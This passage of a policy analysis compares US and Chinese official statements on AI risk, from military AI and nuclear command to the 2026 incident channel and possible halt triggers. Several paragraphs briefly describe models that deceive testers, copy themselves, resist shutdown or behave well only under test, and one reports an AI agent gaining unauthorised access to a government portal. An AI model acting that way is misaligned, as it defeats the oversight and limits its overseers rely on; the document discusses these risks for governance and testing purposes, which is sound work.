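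The American definition covers far more weapons than the Chinese one because it includes any system that selects and engages targets by itself. But the Pentagon uses the definition to decide which weapons need special review, not which to ban. The two positions are therefore compatible in practice, but this is of little use because neither definition would ban the drone swarm.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that even in American debates, people confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous systems. The US and Chinese governments could therefore both announce support for banning "lethal autonomous weapons" and mean quite different machines.

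### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase Chinese diplomats had used in the 2021 position paper.

The statement is a political commitment with no legal force. It does not define "human control" or provide a way to check compliance. Its best feature is that it names one decision that both governments want people to make, which is much more specific than a promise to be responsible.

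The Lima commitment also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than some summaries suggest. Camp and Bachman, who consider it the most significant result of the two countries' talks on AI up to then, describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. If an AI early-warning system mistakenly reported 200 incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision. The commitment would be intact even though a false alarm from an AI system led to the war.

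Biden's framework on prohibited uses would have covered more of this case because it protected both the actions that inform a president's decision and those that carry it out. The Senate committee's draft bill is closer to the Lima wording. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but omits a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

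Neither government appears to have formally reaffirmed the statement since Trump returned to office. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two sides announced a channel for AI incidents and plans for a memorandum on military crisis communications, but it does not mention the nuclear pledge. China's 2025 white paper stresses in its chapter on nuclear policy that units act only on the Central Military Commission's orders, which is consistent with human control but does not amount to a promise to keep AI out.

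Neither side seems to have repudiated the pledge, which is easy to keep because few leaders would want to hand a machine their most important power. A limit on AI in early warning or command and control would be harder to agree on. China is trying to improve both, according to the white paper. Chinese officials see faster warning and response as ways to make sure that the country's weapons survive an attack, so they would have a strong reason to refuse such a limit.

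### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, also show what each government will endorse. None of the resulting documents is binding.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

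The call to action at The Hague was general enough for both governments to support. The "blueprint" at Seoul was more specific and included human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but declined to support the document. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted similar but narrower wording, so the nuclear principle by itself was probably not why China declined. Chinese officials prefer to handle arms control through the United Nations, and the 2025 white paper rejects attempts to replace it.

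At A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, which called for testing, risk assessments and clear human responsibility. The United States, which had previously led the effort, stayed out, having also changed its policy at home. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to bind themselves if their adversaries don't.

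### Accident and advantage

In the table, "named" and "implied" mean the same as in the earlier tables. "Accident" includes unintended escalation, and "advantage" means a rival's gain from military AI.

| Text | Accident | Advantage | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Named | Absent | Binding on the Pentagon; update due September 2026, not confirmed |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Named | Absent | Not binding; not withdrawn by NSPM-11 |
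| NSM-25 (2024) | Named | Named | Replaced June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Implied | Named | Current policy plan |
| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | Named | Named | Current internal policy |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Implied | Named | In force |
| Chinese position paper (2021) | Named | Named | Current diplomatic statement |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Implied | Implied | Current diplomatic statement |
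| Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons (2022) | Implied | Absent | Diplomatic proposal |
| Chinese white paper (2025) | Named | Named | Current policy statement |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Implied | Absent | Not binding; no known formal reaffirmation |

A shared rule can reduce the danger of accidents for both countries. If the United States and China each fitted their drones with a reliable way to call off an attack, a software fault over the Taiwan Strait would be less likely to start a war. Neither would have to trust the other's intentions much, because each would also benefit from being able to call off its own drones.

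The same rule would not limit military advantage. If the United States had more drones with better software, Chinese officials would fear them just as much even with off switches, and might fear them more, since a reliable weapon is easier to use. In NSPM-11, Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, which is almost exactly what China asked major countries not to seek in its 2021 paper.

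The two fears also affect each other. In a letter to the Pentagon about the update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident that made the United States lose access to foreign bases. In this scenario, rushing to gain an advantage creates an accident risk that a rival exploits. CSIS argues instead that delay is dangerous because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. It proposes that American forces experiment now in their own exercises, where mistakes would presumably do less harm than in battle.

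Fear that the other side will gain an advantage can block even measures to prevent accidents. In the white paper, Chinese officials call it hypocritical to provoke confrontation while asking others to reduce nuclear risks. They want Washington to give up the first use of nuclear weapons and rely on them less, which would change the military balance as well as the risk of a mistake. The same problem would be worse for a limit on frontier models, because each military wants to be the first to have the models that might cause an accident.

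## What have Washington and Beijing said together?

The two governments have said very little together about specific AI risks. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which names several catastrophic risks. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither published text names a risk or defines an incident.

### The Bletchley Declaration

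Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, two days after President Biden signed his executive order. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting nonbinding declaration, which deals mainly with frontier models.

The signatories said such models could become dangerous through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation. They also accepted that the models' most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it.

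The declaration is the closest the two governments have come to a joint list of catastrophic risks, and it includes loss of control, which American documents name inconsistently. But its entries are too brief to show that both governments mean the same harm, the same actor and the same feature of the system. For example, it lists the field of "biotechnology" without specifying whether the concern is a terrorist, a state laboratory or a careless researcher. The signatories also allowed for different national approaches to the same risks.

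Negotiators tried to be more precise at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The United States signed the ministers' statement there, but China did not. The statement described models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. The signatories also planned to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe.

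Four months after the Seoul summit, TC260 listed chemical and biological weapons, self-replication and uncontrollable AI in Framework 1.0. Beijing's objection in Seoul was therefore probably to something other than the dangers described there, such as the forum or the thresholds. Both governments may worry about a risk even if it is missing from their joint texts.

The United States later became the reluctant one. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the new Trump administration refused to.

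### Two UN resolutions

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the 21 March resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China led the 1 July resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Each government supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI.

The American resolution warns that improperly designed or maliciously used AI could increase the risk of accidents and compound threats from "malicious actors". Most of its other warnings concern discrimination, unequal access to technology and unreliable information. The Chinese resolution is about sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. Neither resolution mentions weapons of mass destruction or AI escaping human control.

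One clause of the March resolution calls on countries to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. China joined the consensus on this wording. But the clause covers the use of a system, not its training, and each government would decide for itself whether a system violated human rights. Washington and Beijing disagree about what violates human rights more than about almost anything else in AI policy.

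The number of countries involved probably made catastrophic risks hard to include. Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about what a frontier model might do. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a later session on AI governance that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The American delegation took part only at working level.

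### The Geneva talks and their readouts

Biden and Xi agreed at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House announced beforehand that the American delegation would come from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and that it aimed to exchange views on how each government understood those risks.

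The Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks included the CAC, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The talks could have drawn Chinese officials' attention to the weapons clause in Biden's order, which TC260 echoed four months after the talks. But the order was already public, so the officials could have found the clause on their own.

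*Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both governments called the talks constructive. Their official accounts otherwise differed in emphasis. The Americans stressed safe and trustworthy AI and said they had raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and they called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

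Neither readout lists shared risks. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes the agenda as the risks of AI technologies, global governance and "issues of mutual concern", a phrase that could cover anything. Camp and Bachman judged the results modest.

In August 2024 the two sides agreed to arrange a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It did not take place before Biden left office. The Geneva channel then ended with the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Before the 2026 talks, Asia Society considered the presidents' November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

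### From Beijing to New York

President Trump revived the idea when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This narrow subject was promising because both governments' documents already describe terrorists or unskilled amateurs using AI to make weapons.

The Chinese account was much vaguer. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance but did not mention terrorists or any other danger. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted. The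 protocol was therefore an American description of what the talks might achieve, and the two governments had not agreed on its text.

The dialogue took four months to begin. Xiao Qian's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) noted that the two leading AI powers had held no official talks on the subject for two years, even as accidents with frontier systems became more common. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first talks under Trump would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

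Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats", he told reporters, which suggests that the two sides did not yet have one.

Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal and that the talks had left out export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made the meeting easier, but it left unresolved one of the clearest conflicts between the two lists, because TC260 lists such controls among the risks of AI.

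### The September texts, line by line

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the visit late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both accounts, and the table compares them.

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
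| Status of the dialogue | "established" | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Risks named | None | None |

The passages are so close, apart from the name of the technology, that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. The small differences in timing and in the status of the dialogue matter little in practice.

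The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese passage does not use the term, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), the first report of the agreement by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Beijing may have accepted Trump's term privately without adopting it in its public statements.

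The name would matter in a dispute about what the agreement covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. By that definition, if an ordinary AI agent crashed a power station's computers, the crash would be an "AI incident" but not an "SI incident". Trump uses the two terms interchangeably, so his administration is unlikely to take the narrow reading, but a later one could.

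The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from China Economic Net, describes the channel as covering *shijian* (事件), which can mean any notable event as well as an accident or attack. It also cites false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse as reasons why cooperation is urgent. Of these risks, only malicious misuse could include a catastrophe. Some Chinese readers evidently think first of everyday harms when the two governments agree to discuss "risks".

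The final texts are also weaker than Bessent's proposal. He had asked for a "notification mechanism" limited to national security, a term that suggests each side would report certain events. The governments instead agreed to a "communication channel" for incidents of any kind, which only lets them talk if they choose. The texts also omit his earlier idea of a protocol on terrorists.

### Which incidents does the channel cover?

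Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not explain what counts as an incident. Berkowitz also found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. ABC News called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

Bessent has said the most about the channel's purpose. By mid-November he was describing it as a way for each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

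Bessent's description at least identifies whose models a government must watch, but it does not define "serious". In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The model was American, so Bessent's November version might require Washington to warn someone. But no Chinese system was involved, and the incident might not meet his September condition that national security be at stake.

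The two governments also plan a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis. Neither has explained which channel they would use to discuss an accident with an AI-guided drone.

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments set up a hotline for use "in time of emergency", without listing the emergencies. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline. A notification duty like the one of 1971 would require an agreed definition of the incidents it covers, which the two governments lack.

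A channel between Washington and Beijing can be useful even if the two governments have never agreed on what "loss of control" means. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American electricity utility while pursuing an innocent task, a quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation.

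The channel would be much less useful for dangers that appear before anything goes wrong. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in late 2026, no model had escaped and no attack had taken place. A government could reasonably treat such a finding as a discovery rather than an incident, and not report it.

### What Chinese commentators expected from November

The fullest public account of what the November talks might cover comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, someone involved in the Chinese negotiations explains that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific questions in November. The account then proposes three subjects, which are its own suggestions and not an agreed agenda:

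- how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report them
- how to place AI governance in a broader exchange in which China participates fully and more countries are heard

The proposal on reporting is more demanding than anything Bessent has described in public, since it includes consequences for a government that fails to report. It also lists models that escape or get out of control as events to report, which is evidence that people close to Chinese officials consider loss of control a suitable subject for talks with Washington.

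But Yuyuan Tantian says "major risk" still has to be defined, and argues that later coordination is impossible without a definition. An American proposal, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise makes agreeing on definitions and a taxonomy the first task of such a dialogue. This suggests that the two governments don't yet have a common list of risks.

As of early December, neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident or a list of risks from the November talks.

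### Human control and global rules

In Washington, Xi said more about risk than the two governments did in their joint wording. He told Trump that the two sides could jointly guard against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). He also said they should ensure AI is "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two phrases match the Bletchley signatories' distinction between deliberate misuse and problems of control, but Xi did not mention a weapon, an attacker or a particular failure.

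Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point about human control in October and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The Trump administration rejects rules of that kind. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

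At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter suggested to Guo that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach, with its focus on safety and alerts, than China's broader one, and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

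The leaders restated this disagreement in November during the Asia-Pacific economic summit, which China hosted in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, and Xi called for keeping AI under human control. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government can require human control through its own laws. But an agreed halt to training would be a kind of international rule, so Trump's objection would apply whatever risk the halt was meant to prevent.

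### A shared list, or only a willingness to talk?

The table covers the texts that the two governments have endorsed together or issued in parallel, using the same categories as for each country's own documents. None of these texts is binding.

| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack using AI | Loss of control | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Implied ("biotechnology") | Named ("cybersecurity") | Named | Absent |
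| UN resolution led by the US (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Excluded |
| UN resolution led by China (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Excluded |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement (2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named, mainly for nuclear weapons |
| September texts (2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The talks could be read as confirming a shared list of risks. Neither government appears to have renounced the Bletchley Declaration, and Bessent's protocol on terrorists and Xi's remarks on misuse and human control fit the same broad headings. On this reading, the September texts are short because officials had little time and saw no need to repeat what both sides accepted.

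The shortage of time is a good reason not to treat the missing categories as evidence of disagreement, though it isn't evidence of agreement either. Bessent and Xi made their remarks separately, and neither government has publicly endorsed the other's wording. The Bletchley Declaration is a joint text, but the Trump administration did not negotiate it and has since replaced much of the policy that accompanied it.

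The evidence therefore points more to a willingness to talk than to an agreed list of risks. Bessent named a group of dangerous users in May, and a kind of harm and a duty to notify in September, but none of these appeared in the published texts. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

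Outside experts still see misuse by non-state groups as the best place to start. Tsinghua's CISS calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests beginning with cyber and biological risks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that officials exchange technical practices on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiating anything like an arms control deal. That might produce shared tests and definitions more quickly, but each government would still decide for itself what to do when a model failed a test.

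## Could the shared categories become shared halt triggers?

None of the four categories is ready to become a shared halt trigger. Help with biological and chemical weapons comes closest, because both governments fear the same users and researchers know how to measure what a model adds. Hacking ability is easier to measure, but both governments want it for themselves. A model may hide a loss-of-control problem from its testers. The danger of military AI depends mostly on how armed forces use a model, which nobody can measure during training.

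### Five premises

For a danger to work as a halt trigger, five things would have to be true:

1. Both governments name the danger.
2. They mean the same thing by it.
3. Testers can tie it to a measurable property of a model.
4. Each government would accept the other's evidence.
5. Each would rather stop than gain the capability.

Official texts are good evidence of what each government names and means. They contain very little about measurement, evidence or willingness to stop.

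A government is willing to stop if it would rather both countries stopped than both had the capability. Such a government might still be tempted to continue in secret, because being the only one with the capability could look better than either outcome. Even if both governments were willing, each would therefore need convincing evidence that the other had stopped.

| Premise | CBRN misuse | Loss of control | Cyberattack | Military use |
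|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both name it | Yes | Partly. China names it, but current US policy only implies it | Yes | Yes, in defence and diplomatic texts |
| Same meaning | Mostly, for amateurs and terrorists but not state laboratories | Partly, for models that deceive their testers | Partly, for unskilled criminals | Partly. Both fear accidents, but each also fears the other's advantage |
| Measurable in a model | Partly. Trials with novices work but need many people | Partly. A model may behave well only during tests | Mostly. Hacking tasks have clear results | No. The harm depends on how armed forces use the model |
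| Each accepts the other's evidence | Doubtful. Realistic tests contain weapons knowledge | Possible. The tests contain few state secrets but need access to unreleased models | Unlikely. The US benchmark is secret | No. Neither military would open its systems |
| Each would rather stop | Partly. Neither wants amateurs to have weapons, but both want the biology | Probably, if both thought the danger was close | No, apart from narrow pauses | No. Each wants to be ahead |

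### Tying a danger to a measurement

Testers can measure hacking ability fairly directly by checking whether a model breaks into a practice network. Measuring how much a model helps with weapons takes longer, because the danger depends on what a person can do with the model. For loss of control, testers can check whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown. But some models have recognised when they were being tested and changed their behaviour, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

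AI companies have not solved the problem in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the industry's common threshold for biology as a model that, compared with other resources, significantly enables non-experts to create biological threats. The comparison makes the threshold testable in principle, but somebody still has to quantify "significantly".

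According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), one developer has set numerical limits for its model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The first limit would make a poor halt trigger because it measures refusals. A company could meet it by training the model to refuse, but anyone who got around the refusals could still obtain the dangerous knowledge. The second limit would allow a model that lied 49% of the time on the test.

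Military use has no equivalent figure. A rule that people must decide on a nuclear launch governs how a weapon is used, so a developer could train a model of any size or ability without breaking it. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That broader agreement sets no measurable limit on training either.

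### Accepting the other side's evidence

Both governments have shown some interest in common testing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reported that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from the same month, proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. However, EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the new dialogue did not list testing before release. It is also much easier for a government to exchange testing methods than to accept a test result that would stop its own companies.

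Researchers already share some tools. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for dangerous biological knowledge in 2025, it used software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, wants scientists from both countries to work out which capabilities to test and how outsiders could check them without seeing model weights or trade secrets. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls it naive to think verification can completely take politics out of the technology.

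Nuclear testing offers a precedent for a numerical limit between rivals. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. They then argued for years over how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic readings, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. Seismic readings in other countries can reveal an underground explosion but not a training run, so each government would need access to the other's data centres or some other way to check that a halt was real.

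### Stopping or gaining the capability

President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report of Bessent's speech. The two governments would probably disagree about how a halt would affect that leadership. American models are some months ahead, so an American company would probably meet the halt condition first. If both countries had to stop then, China would be stuck behind, but if China could keep training until its models reached the same level, the United States would lose its lead.

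American export controls on chips make the first arrangement harder for Beijing to accept, because China would be freezing a gap that it blames partly on Washington. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides had still not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

How much a country would lose by stopping also depends on the danger. Neither government gains when an amateur can grow a virus, but a model that teaches this may also speed up vaccine research, so officials would probably rather filter the model's training data or restrict who can use it than halt its development. A halt makes sense for weapons misuse only if those measures fail.

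Of the shared categories, uncontrollable models should be the easiest for a government to give up, because it gains little from a system it can't direct. In practice, officials would have to judge a model that was very useful and mostly followed instructions but had deceived its testers a few times. Some would see the deception as a reason to stop, and others as an engineering problem to fix before the other country did.

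The best evidence that a government would halt AI work over the risk of cyberattack is the US government's request that AI companies pause research on breaking encryption. But giving up a general hacking capability would be a much larger sacrifice for the NSA or its Chinese counterparts.

### Thresholds that others have proposed

Governments made their main joint attempt to agree on limits for AI risk at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, the signatories, who did not include China, promised to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. Even if they had finished setting these thresholds, a developer that reached one might not have halted, because it could add safeguards and keep training.

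Chinese and Western scientists proposed more specific limits at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing that March. Under the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
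- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The line on copying is nearly a yes-or-no question, so it would be the easiest to test. The others depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The scientists recognised this and called for ways to turn the lines into tests before any model was likely to cross them. They also wanted developers to prove that their models would not cross them.

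In Shanghai in July 2025, a similar group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called for "global verifiable red lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to the IDAIS website. The group also warned that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' control. This complicates a halt trigger, because if a model has already crossed the line, the governments must either halt at once or move the line.

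Neither statement has official standing with either government, but there seems to be some sympathy for them inside the Chinese system. Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to them, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Two people from CAICT, a state research institute, signed the Shanghai statement.

The most detailed Chinese thresholds are in a July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It sets yellow lines, which give early warning, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework to 18 models from Chinese and Western developers. It found that none had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed a yellow line for biological and chemical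 risks. The models tested are now well over a year old.

The researchers set numerical values for several yellow lines. They based one on two tests of how well people and models handle problems in laboratory instructions. Human experts were wrong 61.6% of the time on one test and 21% on the other, so the researchers set the line at the average, 41.3%. A model with a lower error rate deserves extra care.

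Another yellow line is less suitable for a treaty because it combines measures of knowledge and refusal. Its score averages a model's error rates on two tests of hazardous biology with its refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests, and a score below 55% is a warning. A model that answered 88% of the questions correctly on both tests but refused every harmful request would score (12 + 12 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 56%. It would avoid the warning despite scoring well above the 60.5% that human experts got on one of the tests.

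The red lines for biology and cyberattack have no comparable numbers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes one biological red line as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The red line for cyberattack is the ability to cause real-world destruction. Shanghai AI Lab considered existing benchmarks too limited and unrealistic to test for that, and wanted cybersecurity experts to help make the final judgement. The developer of a model in the red zone would have to suspend "development and/or deployment", but could read that as permission to keep the model private and continue training.

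AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* helps define loss of control. Its page uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and puts accidents from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement under a separate heading. The Chinese word *shikong* can cover both, so negotiators could borrow this distinction. The framework is voluntary guidance, although according to Concordia AI, an official from China's economic planning agency has praised the laboratory's principle that safety should keep pace with capability.

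The Strategic Foresight Group prefers to start with computing power. It proposes a band of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations, combined with abilities well beyond those of earlier models, and wants governments to review the band as algorithms improve. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, described the band as a way to decide which models are high-risk, according to ICT4Peace. Reaching the band would therefore trigger closer scrutiny rather than a halt.

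A band is also a poor trigger because its upper end is ten times as many operations as its lower end, and each government could favour the end that suited its own companies. Some frontier models have almost certainly passed the lower end already. GCSP points out that South Korea's rules use roughly 10^26 operations as one reference point, which gives the number some official standing in South Korea but not in an agreement between the US and China.

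| Proposal | Condition | Number | Consequence | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Risk unacceptable without safeguards | Left for later | Not specified | Non-binding; the US signed, China did not |
| IDAIS, Beijing (2024) | Five red lines | None | No system should cross them | None |
| IDAIS, Shanghai (2025) | Verifiable limits on AI behaviour | None | International standards and verification | None |
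| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (2025) | Yellow and red lines | For some yellow lines | Stronger safeguards, then suspension | None; voluntary guidance |
| Strategic Foresight Group (2026) | Computing power and new abilities | 10^26 to 10^27 operations | Closer scrutiny | None |

None of these proposals has a separate threshold for military use. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of an expert roundtable in Athens, does have a section on lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation. But a laboratory could not tell from a limit on weapons when to stop training a general-purpose model.

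### An illustrative trial

Under the hypothetical trigger for biological weapons, both countries would stop training larger models if a model doubled novices' success rate in the laboratory. For example, 5% of the group with only the internet might succeed, compared with 10% of the group with the model. The result would count only if it were statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Luck makes the gap between the two groups vary from one trial to the next. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, depends on the number of people in each group, n:

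standard error = √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / n] = √(0.1375 / n)

With 76 people per group, about as many as in the real laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the standard error is 4.25 percentage points. A gap is significant only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3 points. The true gap is 5 points, so the measured gap is significant only if it exceeds the true one by more than 3.3 points, or 0.78 standard errors. That happens about 22% of the time.

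For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

n = 2.80² × 0.1375 / 0.05² ≈ 431

The trial therefore needs about 430 people per group, or 860 in total.

A government that tested only 152 people would miss the doubling almost four times out of five, so a treaty would have to specify the number of volunteers, their training, the task, the time allowed and the version of the model. It would also have to allow for delay, because a trial with 860 people in real laboratories could take months, and the developer might have a better model by the time it ended.

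A large trial can also trigger a halt by mistake. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a model that gives no help will appear to give statistically significant help in about one in 40 trials. If testers examined 20 such models, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false halt.

The governments could ignore statistical significance and halt whenever the model group succeeded at least twice as often as the control group. With 76 people per group, this rule would trigger a halt about 56% of the time if the model truly doubled the success rate, but also about 22% of the time if the model gave no help.

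Easier tasks would require fewer volunteers. If a model raised success on a single step from 30% to 60%, about 40 people per group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. But someone who can do one step may still be unable to make a weapon.

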